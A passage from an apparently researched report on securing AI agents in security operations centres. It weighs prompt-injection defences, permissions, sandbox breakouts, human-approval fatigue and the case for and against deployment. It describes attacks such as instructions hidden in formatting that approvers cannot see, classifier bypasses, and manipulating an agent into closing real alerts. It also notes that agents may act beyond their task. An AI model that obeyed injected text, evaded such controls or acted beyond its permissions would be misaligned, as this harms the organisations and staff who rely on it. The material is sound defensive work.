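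The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A conventional interpreter runs the program. When the program uses a value from untrusted text, such as a machine's name, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, then checks the tags against a fixed policy before every tool call. A SOC could use such a policy to stop the agent from isolating any machine whose name came from an email.

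An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still make an answer wrong, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, and the program will then use that answer. If the program closes an alert when the second model finds the email harmless, an attacker needs only that one wrong answer to suppress the alert. This makes designs like CaMeL much better at preventing hijacked actions than at preventing suppression.

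They can also make an agent much less useful. CaMeL had a comparatively modest cost on AgentDojo, an older set of test tasks, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all require it, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. These are some of the results, with GPT-4o as the model except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model itself:

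| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks any departures from the plan) | 30% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| Progent (limits which tools the agent may use as it works) | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security in this test means little because it completed no tasks. Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise between security and task completion, but the test used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack almost always defeated Meta SecAlign.

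How much a control reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. In a different test, *INFUSE* (2026), Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. *INFUSE* also tested a simplified control based on CaMeL and found that it barely changed the attack success rate. That result doesn't apply to the full CaMeL system, but it gives buyers reason to be cautious about products that claim to follow the same principle. An organization has to measure both security and usefulness on its own work.

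Investigations are hard to plan in advance because an analyst often can't choose the next search until they see what the last one returned. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans to be useful, but acknowledges that revision lets untrusted data influence the plans again. A SOC could use fixed plans for routine jobs, such as finding and removing copies of a reported phishing email. For open-ended investigations, it could let the agent plan freely but give it no power to act.

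### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Permissions limit the damage when every earlier defense has failed. The most useful step is to separate reading from acting, so that one agent searches the records and recommends an action, and a small conventional program decides whether to carry it out. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, uses this separation. Its program rejects any report that isn't in the required format or that requests an action outside an approved list. The design could also require the target to appear in telemetry that the agent retrieved. That would stop an invented target but not a badly chosen one, such as a payroll server that appears in telemetry every day.

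Nakajima showed the value and limits of narrow permissions. The forensic agent in the demonstrations had administrator access, which let an attacker use it to run commands on other machines. Velociraptor, the tool the agent controlled, also has an "investigator" role that can collect most evidence but can't run commands. This role prevented the attacks that exploited the agent's permissions, but attackers could still hide evidence or mislead the agent, because those attacks only require the agent to read and report.

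An agent should also have its own account. If it uses an analyst's account, it gets all the analyst's rights, and the logs don't show which of the two acted. Staff can restrict, monitor and disable a separate account without locking anyone out. The agent's credentials should be limited in duration and scope, perhaps expiring after an hour and covering only the current case, to reduce what a thief could do with them. A hijacked agent could still misuse its credentials before they expire.

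A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers broke out of the controls around two commercial agent products in 2025. One product, which helped developers fix reported bugs, could run only commands from an approved list. Some of those commands could start other programs, so a stranger who could submit a bug report could run any program on the server. From there, the researchers reached cloud storage with copies of the code the product worked on.

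The other product let customers build their own agents. Its sandbox didn't restrict outgoing connections and kept data from earlier sessions. The developers of the bug-fixing product had relied on the company's existing security monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents under accounts with few permissions, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and using context to decide whether to allow each request. In a SOC, for example, the agent might be allowed to isolate a machine only while that machine has an open alert.

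These controls need regular upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because staff have to configure each new capability. Detailed rules can also become so complicated that people make mistakes or weaken them to get work done.

### When human approval helps

Approval adds protection if the approver can recognize a harmful action and has the time and authority to refuse it, but often one of these is missing. In the bug-fixing product that IBM tested, a project's owner had to approve each report before the agent worked on it. The testers hid instructions in formatting that appeared as blank space on the owner's screen. The agent could read these instructions, but the owner was approving the report without seeing them.

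Approval prompts can also give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

People review an agent's permission prompts less carefully as the prompts accumulate. In a test that Hyrax, a software vendor, describes using Anthropic's figures, human testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Overall, they stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts,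 though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the automated alternative. The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire attack also got past the same kind of classifier with commands that looked safe. A classifier may stop ordinary dangerous commands better than a tired person does and still fail against an attack designed to fool it.

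Standing rules might spare users repeated prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on an AI reviewer, and one set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

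The group with rules did worst, blocking about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved each one. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked. They let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, 133 of which they had personally approved. Security analysts might judge better than these participants, but they also see far more than 18 actions a day.

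*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of how reviewers tire to argue that asking them for approval less often can be safer. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, including five dangerous ones spread evenly through the day, and a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% of those in later requests. A reviewer who checks everything stops about 0.3 dangerous actions a day. If software instead sends the reviewer only the 25 riskiest actions, including four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about 0.7. Most of the dangerous actions still go ahead, so approval can't be the only safeguard.

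A SOC can make approval more effective in several ways:

- Request it only for actions that would do serious harm or that the agent is unsure about.
- Show the effect of the action, such as "cuts off the payroll server", and whether staff can undo it.
- Show the original evidence as plain text, including anything that formatting would hide.
- Plant harmful requests from time to time and count how many the approvers catch.

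*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planted errors and suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. For example, an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts shouldn't approve the agent's closures. Attackers may also target the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries.

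Nakajima's checklist covers whether the agent's answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the task. A false report that a machine is clean would pass all three checks. To catch it, the approver has to look at some of the evidence without the agent's help.

### Making mistakes small and reversible

Some harmful actions will get through, so the agent should use the most reversible action that does the job. It can disable an account instead of deleting it, or quarantine an email instead of erasing it. Temporary actions are safer still. If a network block expires after four hours unless a person renews it, a mistaken block will end even if nobody notices it, but so will a necessary one. Reversible actions can still do harm. If an agent disconnects a payroll server, people may be paid late even though the server can be reconnected. Nobody can recall data that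 an agent has leaked. A wrongly closed alert can be reopened only if someone looks at it again, so staff should recheck a random sample of closed alerts.

A limit on how many machines an agent may change reduces the damage from one bad decision, much as a staged release would have contained the CrowdStrike outage. If an agent can isolate five machines an hour and staff notice a problem within two hours, it will wrongly isolate about ten machines, not thousands. The limit has to be enforced by software the agent can't change, and it should apply to the combined total for all of the organization's agents.

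A limit on isolations slows the response to real attacks that spread quickly, so staff need a way to raise it. An attacker could also trigger false isolations to use up the limit before the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore alert a person immediately.

To repair the damage, staff need to know what the agent did. The agent's user account should be able to add records to a separate system but not edit or delete them. Eykholt and colleagues found that agent products didn't always log what the agent had read, planned and done. Keeping all of this text is expensive, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content. A hash is a short value computed from the data that changes when the data changes. It can reveal tampering but can't restore the original, so the full content has to be kept somewhere the agent can't delete it. Shah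 and Kathrotia also cite a system that split diagnosis into four logged stages, which let engineers find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there.

Staff have to be able to work without the agent. They should practice revoking its credentials as well as stopping its program, because something it started earlier may still be running. They also need a plan for the workload, since ten analysts who each handle 40 alerts a day can review only 400 of the 3,000 that a large organization might receive. They should use simple rules that don't depend on the agent to choose which 400 to review, and run a drill to check whether real attacks are among them.

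### One agent before and after

The company in the earlier mapping example has a SOC agent that reads web logs, emails and endpoint records. It can close alerts, isolate machines and run scripts. Suppose the company makes these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Web logs | The agent reads every field | Labels replace usernames, and a conventional program describes page addresses |
| Emails | The agent reads the full text | A model without tools reads them and answers fixed questions |
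| Account | A shared administrator account with a permanent password | A read-only account with credentials that expire after an hour |
| Closing alerts | The agent closes any alert | Fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to analysts, who also recheck a sample of the others |
| Isolating machines | The agent isolates any machine for any length of time | A separate program isolates up to five laptops an hour, for four hours each, and an analyst must approve isolating a server |
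| Scripts | The agent writes and runs its own | The agent recommends a script from a tested set, and an analyst runs it |
| Records | The agent keeps its own log | A separate system records each action |

Before the changes, one malicious email could lead the agent to run a script with administrator rights across the company. Now an email can't cause a script to run unless an analyst approves it. The agent can disconnect at most 20 laptops at once, unless an analyst approves something harmful. Of the nine urgent pairs on the company's original map, the three that involve scripts now depend on an analyst's decision. The other six remain, but each can do less damage.

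The company still faces these risks:

- A believable cover story leads the model that reads emails to give a wrong answer, and the agent closes a real alert.
- An intruder forges a laptop's records, and the agent isolates a healthy machine or leaves the infected one connected.
- An attacker uses up the isolation limit just before the real attack.
- An analyst approves a harmful script because the agent's report includes convincing details.
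- The agent includes confidential information in a report or in a search on an outside service.
- A software update adds a field that outsiders can write, and nobody updates the templates.
- The agent makes an ordinary mistake, or does something harmful unprompted, within the permissions it still has.

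## Deciding whether to deploy the agent

After testing an agent and limiting what it can do, an organization still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Informed people disagree about this. The AI Now Institute advises against using agents for cyber defense at all. Six government cyber agencies advise limited adoption, starting with low-risk tasks. AI developers and the US government want defenders to adopt AI faster.

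### The case against defensive agents

The AI Now Institute bases its advice on the Friendly Fire experiment, in which coding agents ran a hostile program they were supposed to check. AI Now argues that this weakness comes from the design of language models, so developers can't fix it within the model, and every agent built on a language model has it. A defensive agent can't avoid hostile material, and in critical infrastructure a single hijacking could do more damage than years of saved labor would make up for.

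AI Now therefore advises against agents in cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure. More generally, it advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if one of these is also true:

- The agent can run any code it likes.
- It has access to a security-critical environment, including the machine it runs on.
- Its output goes unsanitized into an automated system, or informs decisions about security or safety.

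The last condition rules out even a SOC agent that only gives advice. AI Now doesn't think human oversight solves the problem, because people under time pressure trust the machine too much or tire of its prompts. Evidence on approval prompts supports that concern.

AI Now's experiment doesn't measure how much risk remains once an organization has restricted an agent. In its advice, AI Now also says little about the downsides of having no agent, which matter to a SOC where nobody investigates nearly half of the alerts.

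### The case for starting small

The joint guidance that CISA announced in May is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the four other agencies. It covers AI agents in general and sorts their risks into five categories:

| Risk category | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments |
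| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at startup, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval |
| Behavior | An agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A small flaw makes several agents repeat work until the system is overloaded, and they then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

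The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and consider them best suited to repetitive, well-defined work. They also recommend considering other solutions first, including dropping a process that has little value. No agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Taken literally, this advice would exclude most SOC work, since security logs and employees' emails are sensitive. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. They recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

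The main benefit of this approach is that an organization learns how its own agent fails while failures still do little damage. The organization can also start without knowing whether anyone will ever fix prompt injection. However, ASD's ACSC and its partners give no numerical threshold for low risk and don't specify how well an agent must perform before it gets more access.

### The case for moving faster

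OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, sometimes with no human involvement, so defenders have little time to prepare. A defender who refuses to use AI doesn't stop attackers from using it. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws and fix them first, an opportunity that most attackers lack. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* expresses the hope that this could lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

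President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports faster defensive use of AI. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would expand federal support for AI-enabled defensive tools. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

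The order makes the argument about attackers only indirectly, by telling prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. Its provisions on defense refer to AI tools rather than agents, and none mentions that attackers could hijack such tools. This omission matters most for small organizations. A local utility with two security staff may have a lot to gain from a defensive agent but little ability to test one.

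OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises customers to isolate agents, define which systems they may access and monitor their actions. It also encourages customers to replace full access with auto-review mode, which is safer but didn't stop the Friendly Fire attack. OpenAI gives no figures on how well these measures contain prompt injection or how much they reduce an agent's usefulness.

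### What Project Glasswing and Daybreak have achieved

The best evidence for faster adoption comes from two programs that use AI to find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. OpenAI's Daybreak offers models and code-scanning tools to defenders. These are the main results from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on June 22:

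| Program | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | Partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | The partners |
| Glasswing | Of 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating | Mostly six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Glasswing | Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them | Anthropic |
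| Daybreak | Reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, across more than 30,000 scanned codebases | Human reviewers, with totals from OpenAI |
| Daybreak | More than 500,000 findings were judged fixed automatically | OpenAI's system |

The 90.6% figure is the most convincing because outsiders did most of the checking. OpenAI's totals are harder to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many findings were false.

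*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared these claims with Anthropic's public records about five months into Glasswing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings by then, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also criticized the small number of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release more details.

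Anthropic says the number is low partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before public disclosure. But it acknowledges that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Faster patching has risks too. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages that seem to result partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

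Glasswing and Daybreak are good reasons to use AI to search code for flaws, but they provide much less support for using an agent to triage alerts or isolate machines. A code-scanning agent can work on an isolated copy of the code, and a person can check each finding before anything changes, whereas a SOC agent has to judge live events, often quickly. The closest evidence for a SOC agent is Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. We can't tell from one success how much fraud the model missed or how many honest customers it flagged.

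### Whether controls outside the model are enough

The three positions differ partly because they rest on different standards. AI Now doubts that limits on an agent's autonomy can fully solve a problem in the model's design. The government agencies and OpenAI recommend layers of controls to reduce the risk, without promising to remove it.

Whether controls are enough depends on the kind of harm. Nakajima's demonstrations showed that narrow permissions can block harmful actions but can't stop an attacker from making the agent give a false answer.

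An organization should therefore ask whether one wrong answer could be disastrous. If so, AI Now's advice is persuasive, unless people can check the answer independently. If only a destructive action could be disastrous, the organization can block the agent from taking such actions and still use it for other work.

### Whether people can still respond fast enough

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers are using frameworks originally built to test defenses. These let AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, thoroughly and cheaply. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which an agent given very basic instructions found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90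 minutes.

The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses, and it believes good security practice can prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. The Argentine case fits this view, since SQL injection has an exact fix. The attacks also tend to be noisy and so easier to detect, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks might be stealthier.

A week later, the NCSC responded to a more worrying result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The network had no security team responding, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show how often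 such attacks would succeed against a defended company. The NCSC still advises organizations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days.

Patching at human speed therefore looks increasingly inadequate, but not every SOC needs an autonomous agent. Removing an old server from the internet requires no AI. A fixed rule can isolate a laptop as quickly as an agent can, without the risk of following instructions planted by an attacker. An agent adds the most when a case needs judgment and nobody is available, as with an unusual login at three in the morning.

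The NCSC is cautious about handing control to agents. It envisions "blue" agents that defend systems at machine speed, according to Futurescot. But Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, recently warned that autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

### Whether an agent is still useful with tight permissions

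An agent is most likely to remain useful under tight permissions if its work involves only reading. For example, it can search a copy of a program for flaws or gather evidence about an alert without changing anything. An agent meant mainly to stop attacks within seconds loses more of its value if a person must approve each step.

It's unclear from published tests how much usefulness an agent loses when its security is tightened. Replacing outsiders' text with labels barely affected one IT repair agent's performance, while CaMeL's strict separation of planning and data prevented another agent from completing any of its tasks. An organization can compare broad and tight permissions by replaying the same month of past alerts under each in a disposable copy of its systems, then measuring the time saved and counting the attacks caught. If the agent is useful only with permissions the organization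 considers too dangerous, the organization shouldn't deploy it.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how much hijacking risk an organization could accept. Suppose an agent helps with 50 incidents a year and saves $20,000 on each, for a total benefit of $1 million. Attackers make ten serious attempts a year to hijack it, and each success costs $5 million. All of these numbers are invented. The benefit and the expected loss are equal when:

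probability of success = annual benefit ÷ (attempts per year × loss per success)

= $1 million ÷ (10 × $5 million) = 2%

If more than 2% of the attempts succeed, the agent costs more than it saves on average. Halving the possible loss doubles the probability that the organization can tolerate:

| Loss per success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% |
| $5 million | 2% |
| $2.5 million | 4% |
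| $1 million | 10% |

Tighter permissions can therefore be worthwhile even if they make the agent less useful. If they halve the possible loss but reduce the benefit by a quarter, to $750,000, the break-even probability still rises from 2% to 3%. The agent's ordinary mistakes lower the break-even probability. If it wrongly isolates 20 machines a year, at $10,000 each, the original benefit falls to $800,000 and the break-even probability to 1.6%.

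A good record can be misleading because successful hijackings are rare and expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of succeeding, so that the agent loses the organization $1 million a year on average. If attempts are independent, there is still a 29% chance that none will succeed in three years. An organization that couldn't survive a single $5 million loss should also deploy the agent only if the probability of success per attempt is well below the break-even point.

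It would be a mistake to insert a published attack success rate into this formula. The 90% rate in Pasquini and colleagues' tests of IT repair agents would imply an annual loss of $45 million. But that rate measures how often an agent proposed the attacker's repair, not how often anyone carried it out or what it cost. Suppose 40% of attempts get text to the agent, the agent then proposes the harmful action 50% of the time, and 10% of those proposals get past the permissions and the approver. The overall probability is:

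0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 2%

An attack success rate measured in a laboratory can also be too low. A laboratory may count each message as a separate attempt, but one serious attempt may include hundreds of messages that an attacker revises over several weeks. ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that their results may change with small differences in wording.

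An organization's own tests are more relevant, but they need to be large. About 150 independent attempts without a success would give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 2%, but only for attacks similar to those tested. The number of real attempts is also uncertain. If the rise in AI-assisted attacks doubled that number to 20 a year, the break-even probability would fall to 1%.

### From no agent to wider autonomy

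The calculation so far compares one agent with no agent. An organization can also choose how much authority to give it, and the last increase in authority may be a bad bargain even if the agent is worthwhile overall. Suppose the $1 million benefit and the $5 million loss apply only to an agent with wide autonomy, and more limited versions have smaller benefits and losses. With ten attempts a year and a 1% chance that each succeeds, the results might be:

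| Authority | Annual benefit | Loss per success | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Advice only | $700,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Reversible actions | $900,000 | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Wider autonomy | $1 million | $5 million | $500,000 |

Here, wider autonomy is better than no agent, but limiting the agent to reversible actions is better than both. Moving from reversible actions to wider autonomy adds only $100,000 in benefits and raises the loss per successful attack by $4 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that an attack succeeds is below 0.25%.

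An organization can start with no agent and move up one step at a time. At each step, it needs evidence that justifies the added authority and a list of signs that it should take the authority back:

| Step | Evidence needed | Signs that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | None, but the organization should record how many attacks it misses and how long investigations take | People can't keep up even after the organization has fixed basic weaknesses and tried fixed rules |
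| Advice only | On the organization's own alerts, the agent and its analysts miss fewer attacks than analysts alone, including when testers plant cover stories; analysts reject most of the bad advice that testers plant | Rechecks of dismissed alerts find more missed attacks, or analysts start approving planted errors |
| Reversible actions | The agent passes the damage tests and the checks for unprompted harm; software outside the agent enforces its limits; staff have practiced undoing its actions | The agent acts outside its task, its report contradicts the outside records, or staff can't undo an action in time |
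| Wider autonomy | Months of reversible actions with few serious errors; proof that waiting for approval causes real losses; failed attacks by skilled outsiders who could adapt; a successful drill without the agent | Any successful hijacking or serious unprompted harm, or a drill in which staff can no longer cope without the agent |

The organization should decide separately for each task. It might let an agent remove copies of a confirmed phishing email on its own, limit it to giving advice about servers, and keep it away from the systems that control a power plant. AI Now would reject even the advisory role in cyber defense. The six agencies' phased approach is closer to this sequence, but their limit on sensitive tasks would keep many SOC agents at the first or second step.

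Before deployment, the organization should write down which signs would lead it to reduce the agent's authority, because doing so becomes harder once staff depend on the agent. Someone whose performance isn't judged by the time the agent saves should be able to reduce its authority immediately. In some cases the reduction can be automatic, such as when a separate program makes the agent read-only after it tries a forbidden action. When the agent gets a new model, tool or input, it should go back to only giving advice until it passes the relevant tests again.
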